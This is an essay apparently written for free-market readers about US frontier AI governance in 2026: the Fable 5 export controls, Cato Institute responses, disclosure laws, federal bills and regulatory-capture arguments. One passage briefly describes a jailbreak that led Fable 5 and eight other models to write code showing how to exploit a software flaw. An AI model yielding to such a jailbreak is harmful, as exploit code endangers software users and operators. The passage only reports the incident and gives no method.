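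Ball quotes Tyler Cowen's remark about giving governments some control but not too much, which comes from Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026). Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government under any administration, but he thinks a federal government that feels it has no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing". To prevent this, he proposes "perpetual interference" that also does some good for safety. But officials who get some control may want more, and neither he nor Ball offers evidence about which reaction is more common.

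### The June order

Ball's view was soon tested. That spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had called for an "FDA for AI", which would license frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The administration quickly backed away from the idea, according to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control that opposed it. In late May, Trump dropped a milder order after "a few last-minute calls", according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

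Trump signed a slimmer version on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

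The order adds that nothing in this section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the clause, which only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority. Two standard clauses at the end of the order preserve agencies' existing powers and give companies no right to enforce the order in court.

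ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) reports that Kristian Stout, who liked much of the order, warned on the day it appeared that voluntary review could still become "a de facto gatekeeping regime".

### The Fable export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required a license for two Anthropic models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

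| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
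| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard |

In a letter of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why that risk required these restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

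Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason verbally. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

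Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also took its side in an open letter. Semafor reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. That might justify restricting Mythos, but it does little to explain withdrawing Fable from the American public.

The two sides settled the matter in daily private talks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power, although some of this continued existing cooperation. Lutnick's letter of June 26 recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Washington Examiner's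 *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to change the license requirements. On the same day as the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

Ball's prediction held up well. Within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing, two leading developers were releasing models on terms they had worked out with officials. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called Lutnick's directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

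### Cato's response

Writers at the Cato Institute had opposed pre-approval before the episode, and they quickly condemned the export controls. The day after the letter, Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judged the decision by some old legal principles. People should be able to find out what the rules are, but the public had learned of the decision from Anthropic. People should also know the rules before they act, and hardly anyone had expected export controls. Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and the legal basis for the decision was doubtful. They should also treat like cases alike, so if hacking ability was the reason, other companies should have received letters too. Frazier asked Congress to pass a framework for governing AI.

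Juan Londoño, a Cato policy analyst, went further a month later. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), he called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He accused the FDA of imposing extra reviews for political reasons, but argued that a vetting system established by Congress would at least tie decisions to specific technical risks, publish its reasoning and let companies appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over verbal evidence. Londoño therefore thought the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", and urged Congress to create "a statutorily bound regime" that would apply only to significant risks and subject regulators to oversight.

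He goes too far in inferring from the episode that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the government to test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. The episode is better evidence that cooperating did not protect a company, which is arguably a stronger complaint.

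In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for the voluntary tests and to share the details only with a select group of companies that might take part (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The June order classified the hacking test but did not require secrecy about the rest.

Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that independent checks of a company's safety claims are meant to let the public trust the result. He objected that, under a secret framework, outsiders could not tell whether the evaluators were competent or whether a company had passed because of its political connections. He accepted that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. He also asked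 whether a company could still be liable if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model.

Safety advocates could have written much of this. Londoño even asked how people would know that the models had no serious "loss-of-control risk". People might not have learned this from a published framework, since the order's test covers only hacking. In his October article on the government's power to sanction AI companies, Londoño added that this power threatens constitutionally protected expression and that limits on government are as urgent as limits on developers.

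### Whether a statute would restrain officials

The problem with asking Congress for a statute is that Lutnick already had one, the 2018 act, which lets the Commerce Department send "is informed" letters. Harvard Law Review explains that such a letter is a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export something. Commerce has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, but Lutnick used one to decide who could log in to a chatbot.

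Lawyers disagree about whether he had the power to impose the export controls. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how customers use these models. Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The controls lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to settle the question.

Congress had also written procedural limits into the act. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee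 that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

So a law that set out procedures did not restrain officials. Patel could reasonably say that officials would treat any power Congress grants the same way. Ball could answer that the 2018 act was broad and did not address AI models, which is why he wants a narrow law that does.

Ball's answer is right only if the new law removes some of the executive's existing power. If Congress created a fair testing process, with published criteria and a right of appeal, but left the 2018 act alone, a Commerce Secretary who disliked a test result could still send another letter. To restrain the secretary, the law would have to make the new process the only way to block a model's release on safety grounds, and let a court enforce that quickly. Ball's plan to put private bodies between the state and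 the laboratories has the same gap. Even if a private certifier had reported that the Amazon technique was minor, Lutnick could have ignored it.

### Do government powers shrink?

Free-market audiences usually reply that new government powers rarely shrink. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during a crisis and shrink only partway back afterwards. An article in Lawfare compares laws to zombies because they are "hard to kill" unless they include an expiry date. A paper from the James Madison Institute warns that China turned a registration process for AI into a licensing regime. It adds that a White House that vets models can extract concessions because it can hold up the developer's revenue. Anthropic's promises in June fit that description fairly well.

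The Trading with the Enemy Act shows how executive powers can expand. Congress passed it in 1917 to control dealings with the enemy during the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt cited it to close every bank in the United States. Congress approved within days and extended the relevant powers to any national emergency a president declared. It did not confine them to wartime again until 1977, when it also passed a separate law giving presidents powers for peacetime emergencies.

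The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is a better precedent for Ball. For decades, presidents had wiretapped people inside the United States in the name of national security without asking a court. After a Senate investigation exposed abuses, Congress required orders from a special court and made the procedures set by statute the only legal way to conduct such surveillance. The act took away a power presidents had been using, and it constrained them for more than twenty years.

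Even that case is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized surveillance that bypassed the court. Congress later widened the act by adding Section 702 in 2008. A law that restrained surveillance thus became a way to expand it, though only after a major attack, when officials would probably have demanded more power under any law. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 only because it had an expiry date.

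Officials sometimes give up powers without a new law. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, another set of export controls, in May 2025, and it lifted the Fable controls in under three weeks. But officials can take back powers they gave up voluntarily. The R Street Institute argues that the Fable order is now a standing tool that any administration could use against any laboratory it finds inconvenient.

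Higgs's argument is therefore strong against a law that adds a power to block models, but much weaker against one that replaces a broad power with a narrow one. An expiry date would make sense for any new power but not for the limits on officials, who would regain their old discretion if those limits lapsed.

### How far Cato moved

Cato's writers still oppose pre-approval. In the same article that asks for a statute, Londoño calls such processes "deeply flawed and ultimately an undesirable approach" for AI. In the spring, a federal law on testing models looked like an added regulation in a mostly free market. But by July the government was already acting as a gatekeeper with no published rules, so a law could plausibly reduce its power.

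That made the argument easy for a libertarian institution to accept. Londoño conceded only that the government can have "legitimate concerns" that need a proper process. Neither Londoño nor Frazier had to agree that Fable 5 was dangerous or that developers impose risks on strangers. Asking Congress to act was also not entirely new for Cato. On June 9, three days before the letter, Cato Institute (2026) had listed among its principles preventing a patchwork of state AI policies, which would normally take a federal law.

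Londoño also left the hardest questions open: which risks are significant, who should test for them, and whether officials could ever stop a release. Bills already before Congress answer some of these questions, but he endorsed none of them in his July article.

Anthropic also asks for a statute, in words close to Cato's, but it believes the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent process. Frazier quoted that sentence and praised the standards in it but did not endorse the power to block. The Out of Control article, which itself calls for "a balanced statutory framework", suggests that Anthropic will use the episode to promote the licensing system it wanted all along. A speaker who tells libertarians that a statute would restrain the executive should therefore expect them to ask whether it would also let the executive block a model. If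 it would, many of the people who agreed with Londoño in July will oppose the statute.

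## Disclosure requirements as the least intrusive rule

A law that only requires companies to publish information gives officials no power to block a model. Developers can still train and release what they like and choose their own safety methods, as long as they disclose those methods. Disclosure is therefore the easiest safety rule to defend to people who worry more about government power than about AI.

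Disclosure also fits free-market theory fairly well. Hayek argued that officials can't gather facts scattered among millions of people. The few companies that test a frontier model have the facts about its dangerous abilities, but the insurers, customers and judges who need those facts work outside those companies.

Suppose an insurer knows that one developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage this year and another has a 3% chance, but can't tell which is which (the figures are invented). It has to charge each about $20 million. The careful developer pays twice its expected damage, and the careless one saves nothing by improving. If both publish how they test and secure their models, the insurer can charge something closer to $10 million and $30 million, and the careless developer can lower its premium by improving.

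Disclosure also helps courts. A Cato Institute analysis of a federal bill calls the published documents a "paper trail". After an accident, investigators can compare what the company did with what it said it would do, and judge whether it was negligent or unlucky.

Customers can already refuse to buy from a secretive company, but the strangers a disaster would hurt aren't customers and don't have that option. As Ramakrishnan argued, fear of lawsuits also gives each company a reason to write less down. If every developer must disclose, none can stay silent, although lawyers can still recommend vague wording.

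### From publishing a policy to admitting an auditor

"Disclosure" covers several duties, and some of them go well beyond telling people things.

A requirement to publish a safety policy restricts a company least, because the company writes the policy. But if the law requires the policy to state when the company will stop training a model, the company also has to adopt a rule for stopping.

Incident reporting rules require a company to disclose incidents by a deadline, using a definition of "incident" that the company doesn't set. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require a report only when there has been actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it under California's law. Advocates can reasonably point to that gap when asked what Delangue's reporting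 rule would add.

Whistleblower protection limits what an employer may do to its own staff, so believers in freedom of contract may object to it. The Cato Institute analysis argues for narrow protections because a disgruntled employee could use an accusation to avoid being fired. The argument for whistleblower protection is that employees may be the only people who know that a published claim is false, and protecting them places little burden on a company whose claims are true.

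An audit requires the company to open its records to outsiders. In a lighter audit, they check whether the company followed its own policy, while in a heavier one they assess whether the policy is good enough, which is much the same judgment a regulator would make. King compares the lighter kind to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the heavier kind to grading its arguments.

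### Ball's bargain

In October 2024, Dean Ball published a joint proposal in Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left because he didn't trust the company to handle advanced AI responsibly. They disagreed about much, including how likely a catastrophe is, but agreed that frontier developers should tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, publish the goals they train models to follow, explain why they think their models are safe, and let employees raise concerns without punishment. The proposal was an early sign that a free-market writer and a safety advocate could support the same rule for different reasons.

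Ball turned similar ideas into a bill the next year. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* combines disclosure requirements with the common law of torts and a temporary halt on some state rules.

The disclosure part requires two documents. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past three years must publish a safety and security framework. The framework must cover which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds them, and when it would stop training or releasing a model. If minors may foreseeably use its products, a developer with 25 million monthly US users must also publish a description of how its model should behave, including the rules that users cannot override. So must anyone who makes a language model mainly for children. Companies may black out trade secrets and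 security details, but must explain why and keep a full copy for five years. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules as it enforces the law against deceptive business practices.

Under the draft, courts deciding liability would consider how the developer distributed the model and who could actually control it when the harm occurred. The draft creates no new right to sue or defense. The bill's preamble calls the tort tradition "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to AI, a surprising position for someone who despises the idea of juries second-guessing software design. A published framework would at least give those juries something more definite to judge.

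In return, for three years states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, and general laws would still apply. The halt on new state duties is the concession to free-market readers, and it expires, while the publishing duties have no end date.

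The draft is also weaker on incidents than it looks. It defines a "critical safety incident" in detail but lets the company decide, in its own framework, whom it will tell and how fast.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify. They must publish a safety framework and update it yearly, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. They must also give employees a confidential channel for safety concerns and may not retaliate against people who use it.

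New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets shorter reporting deadlines and somewhat harsher penalties. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The table compares both laws with Ball's draft and the two federal bills.

| | Who must publish a safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | Developers with $1 billion of research spending over three years | As the company's framework promises | Not required | Set by federal trade law |
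| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Same as California | Within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act draft | Same as California | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
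| FRONTIER Act | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Required | Every year, plus a stricter review for the largest | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, otherwise $1 million |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and there is little evidence about compliance. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, but the main claims Boone reported were public nuisance and deception, which long predate SB 53.

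A company with $68 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so California's fine is unlikely to deter it. Damage to its reputation and the possibility that a plaintiff could use the violation in court probably matter more. Even the federal bills' usual fine of $1 million a day would total only about half a percent of revenue if the company broke one rule all year.

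### The federal bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. It took most of its safety duties from the state laws and added licensed auditors. It would also have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized".

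Cato's response was warmer than its general views on regulation would suggest. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress saw a patchwork of state laws and temporary White House orders as the wrong approach. But she warned that presuming in 2026 to know where AI is headed is like presuming in 1996 to know where the internet was headed.

The Cato Institute analysis, written after the Fable export controls, went further. It concluded that light regulation can help innovation if it replaces "unpredictable, ad hoc regimes". It praised the proposal for letting companies plan for risks in their own way. It warned that licensing auditors could lead to regulatory capture, but said private auditors might stop officials from using false safety claims against companies they disliked. Its main objection was that most of the system would expire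 after three years. Free-market writers usually ask for expiry dates, so this objection suggests how much the export controls had raised the value of predictable rules.

Others had objections or doubts. Brad Carson, who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The center-right American Action Forum asked in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* whether lawmakers can separate the development of AI from its use, and whether transparency is enough to govern the largest risks. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause.

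The sponsors cut the draft down and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act in July. All developers of frontier models would have to publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly check that they follow it. Only the very largest would need licensed verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), "loss of control" counts as a reportable incident even if it causes no physical harm, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

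The bill goes beyond disclosure by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It tries to limit this power. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and a federal court can review it. The section is also the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That comes close to the exclusive process that would restrain the executive, but a future Secretary could avoid it by citing the reason given in Lutnick's letter about Fable, the danger of foreign military intelligence using the model. A Senate draft that would let officials block models raises the same concern more strongly.

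The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. It had gone no further by September and was not law in early December 2026.

### Compelled speech

Rights-based libertarians can object that forcing a company to speak is coercion, even if the law forbids nothing. American courts take a version of this objection seriously. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for laws that compel speech. The most lenient lets the government require commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial public interest. Under the middle test, courts also consider whether the law demands more than it needs to, and laws rarely survive the strictest test.

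The leading AI case concerns training data, not safety. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law but applied the middle test and warned that xAI might still win. The case is on appeal.

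Earlier rulings give some idea of how SB 53 would fare in court. The federal appeals court for California suggested that a state could make social media companies publish their existing moderation policies, but it blocked one law that required reports on politically charged topics and another that made online services "opine on" risks to children. Courts have also struck down compulsory cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger.

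A duty to publish an existing safety policy therefore looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to attack, because experts disagree about that risk and the law defines it. California could reply that the company reaches its own conclusion and may say the risk is negligible. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to tie those facts to products people can buy. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave out some of what insurers most want to know.

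Some free-speech arguments about AI regulation concern laws other than disclosure requirements. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if a model's output is not speech, the government could dictate what models must say. A law about a company's safety practices doesn't dictate what its models say. FIRE, a free-speech group, does object to compelled disclosures, but mainly when they are part of sprawling bills that also interfere with how developers design their models.

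### Paperwork that grows, and paperwork nobody checks

A second Cato Institute article explains how disclosure could become control. Officials write "voluntary" standards, and auditors have an incentive to be strict. Developers then find it easier to follow the standards than to explain why they didn't, and their models refuse lawful requests more often. The article suggests limiting disclosure duties to a list of catastrophic harms and keeping them content-neutral.

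The fear that disclosure rules will grow into heavier regulation is reasonable. California required developers to publish their safety frameworks in September 2025, and by May 2026 Illinois legislators had added yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act would also let an official set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, which could slowly turn a duty to publish a policy into a duty to adopt the government's. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

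The FRONTIER Act lets the official in charge raise the thresholds for who is covered but not lower them, so extending the law to smaller companies would take a new act of Congress. That protection should appeal to anyone who worries about growing agencies. King wants the computing threshold to move both ways, because better methods may soon produce equally dangerous models with less computing. That is a good safety argument, but the change would remove a limit that this audience has reason to value.

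The opposite complaint is that a company can publish reassuring documents and nobody will know whether they are true. General law helps a little, because a false safety claim may count as illegal deception. But someone has to discover the falsehood, which is the best argument for adding whistleblower protection and a compliance audit to a publishing rule. The government also needs people competent to read the documents. The Great American AI Act draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. A forum article's title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, sums up one worry about the draft's successor.

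### Preemption as the price

Most of the free-market institutions seem to want federal law to override state law in exchange for accepting a disclosure rule. Ball's draft makes this trade explicitly. Both Cato articles count preemption among the federal draft's benefits, and the one on speech argues for a more meaningful version. They argue that companies will follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide rather than run different safety programs, so California legislators end up governing Texans who cannot vote them out.

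The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. A developer can meet both the California and New York deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours and emergencies within 24. Duplicate filings are a nuisance, but Brookings notes that SB 53 already provides for accepting compliance with comparable federal standards. The patchwork that worries free-market writers consists largely of bills on other subjects, such as hiring, pricing and chatbots.

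This makes the FRONTIER Act a worse deal for them than Ball's draft. It overrides state rules only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A large developer would exchange a few similar state laws for one stricter federal law and still face most of the patchwork of state laws. The same change won over safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

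Free-market groups have tried to get state AI laws preempted without accepting federal safety rules in return, and failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have put no federal safety rules in their place. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) concluded that preemption will require bipartisan compromise. A reader who cares mainly about the patchwork of state laws may therefore accept a federal disclosure law in exchange for ending it, without being persuaded that AI is dangerous.

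Not everyone on the right asks for the trade. TheBlaze's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* defended a Republican transparency bill in Utah that the White House reportedly opposed. It argued that the bill imposed no speech codes or central planning, and warned that conservatives who fight bad rules could end up fighting every rule. A conservative who believes in states' rights may find that case easier to accept than a federal law that would block Utah from acting.

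## Whether safety rules protect the largest AI companies

OpenAI has asked Congress for a federal law on frontier AI, and Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Free-market readers tend to find this suspicious. A company that asks for regulation may be worried about its own product, but it may also have noticed that the regulation would hurt its competitors more than itself.

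### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and then shape it for their own benefit. Control over who may enter the market is usually worth more to an industry than subsidies, which attract newcomers who take a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which American routes and had not admitted a new major airline since 1938.

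Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why the public tolerates rules that enrich a few companies at its expense. Suppose a rule moves $3.4 billion a year from 340 million Americans to five AI companies. Each company gains $680 million, so it is willing to pay for lobbyists. Each American loses $10 and would benefit from a campaign against the rule even without joining it, so hardly anyone campaigns.

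In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle added that politicians can use moral arguments to justify rules that benefit particular businesses. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the bans because their legal competitors had to close. Something similar happened in 1977, when Congress in effect made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulfur, even if they burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and eastern mining companies wanted to protect their high-sulfur coal from competition with cleaner western coal.

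In the AI version, safety researchers are the Baptists and the frontier companies are the bootleggers. Under the theory, the Baptists can still be right. Sulfur does damage lungs, and a reader can believe that AI is dangerous and still expect companies to push for whichever safety rule suits them best. So the details of a rule matter more than the motives of the people who support it.

### The dispute of September 2026

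The argument had been building since June, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI and called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In August, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March and still an adviser to the president, called an AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that models would queue for approval while China accepted no such constraint.

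Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

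Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same commitment the same day.

The second step caused most of the trouble. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to develop products more slowly could easily count as such an agreement. The companies had asked for different things, but critics soon treated "the labs" as one group with the same demands.

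| Request | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every frontier company | Amodei wanted governments to require them. Altman promised to admit them |
| Government help with antitrust law | Amodei. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block unsafe models | Anthropic |
| A federal law that overrides state safety laws | OpenAI, in June |
| Protection from lawsuits over harm | Sacks's charge. Amodei's essay reportedly doesn't mention product liability |

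Sacks replied within a day. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, which he called "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

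The charge about liability goes beyond what Amodei wrote, but it has some basis. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits claiming the device was unsafe, because of a clause in the law on devices. A year later, it let a patient sue over an approved drug because Congress had written no similar clause for drugs. Whether an approval process for AI would protect developers from lawsuits therefore depends on how Congress writes the law, and Congress could rule out that protection in one sentence.

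Sacks was less careful about antitrust. He said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but the Sherman Act might forbid such an agreement. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The suit may fail, but it suggests that Amodei was right to worry about the law. Each company could still slow down alone, but it would fall behind the others.

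The administration sided with Sacks. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson both rejected the idea.

The idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies was older than Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill. Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, wrote the same day that AI executives were predicting the end of the world and wanted an exemption "as a reward". He preferred to make them liable for whatever their bots did.

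Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do together. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggested. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and left-wing critic of monopolies, says in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is much harder to fit within the law.

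### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That sounds to a free-market reader like a cartel, whose members all produce less and keep their places in the market. Karpf (2026), who writes from a quite different political position, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

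But economists who favor markets have long recognized an exception. The public choice economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that a monopolist produces less than competing firms would, so a monopoly that pollutes may already be polluting less. If training frontier models endangers strangers, a cartel that trains them more slowly could leave the public safer but poorer. Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the danger, which the two sides dispute.

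Cartels also tend to lose business to firms outside them. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, wrote in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If he is right, Anthropic could lose its lead over Meta if it voluntarily slowed down for more than four months. That risk is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. It also gives Anthropic a strong reason to ask the government to slow Meta down too, and at that point Stigler's theory becomes a serious objection.

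### Liability as the free-market alternative

Erickson's column makes the fullest case that safety rules are regulatory capture. He argued that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't, while liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic far more. Erickson says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column. It also has Sacks replying to Amodei's essay on a Friday, although the essay only came out on the Saturday.

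Other free-market writers were turning to liability. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, called for it in an interview that Sacks shared on September 16. Nine days later, he said that people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI were funding groups that advocate stronger regulation, which could help a few leading companies shape the rules, according to *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026). Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably gain if the rules protected it, which makes his complaint a little more credible.

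In *The Real AI Fear* (Wall Street Journal), Kessler (2026) argued that liability works much better than regulation at making companies safe. His example was self-driving systems that let the driver read a book until the car asks for help. BMW and Mercedes won approval for such systems in Germany in 2024, but paused them in 2026 and went back to systems that require drivers to watch the road. The companies cited costs, but Kessler was convinced that the real reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash that happened while the driver was reading.

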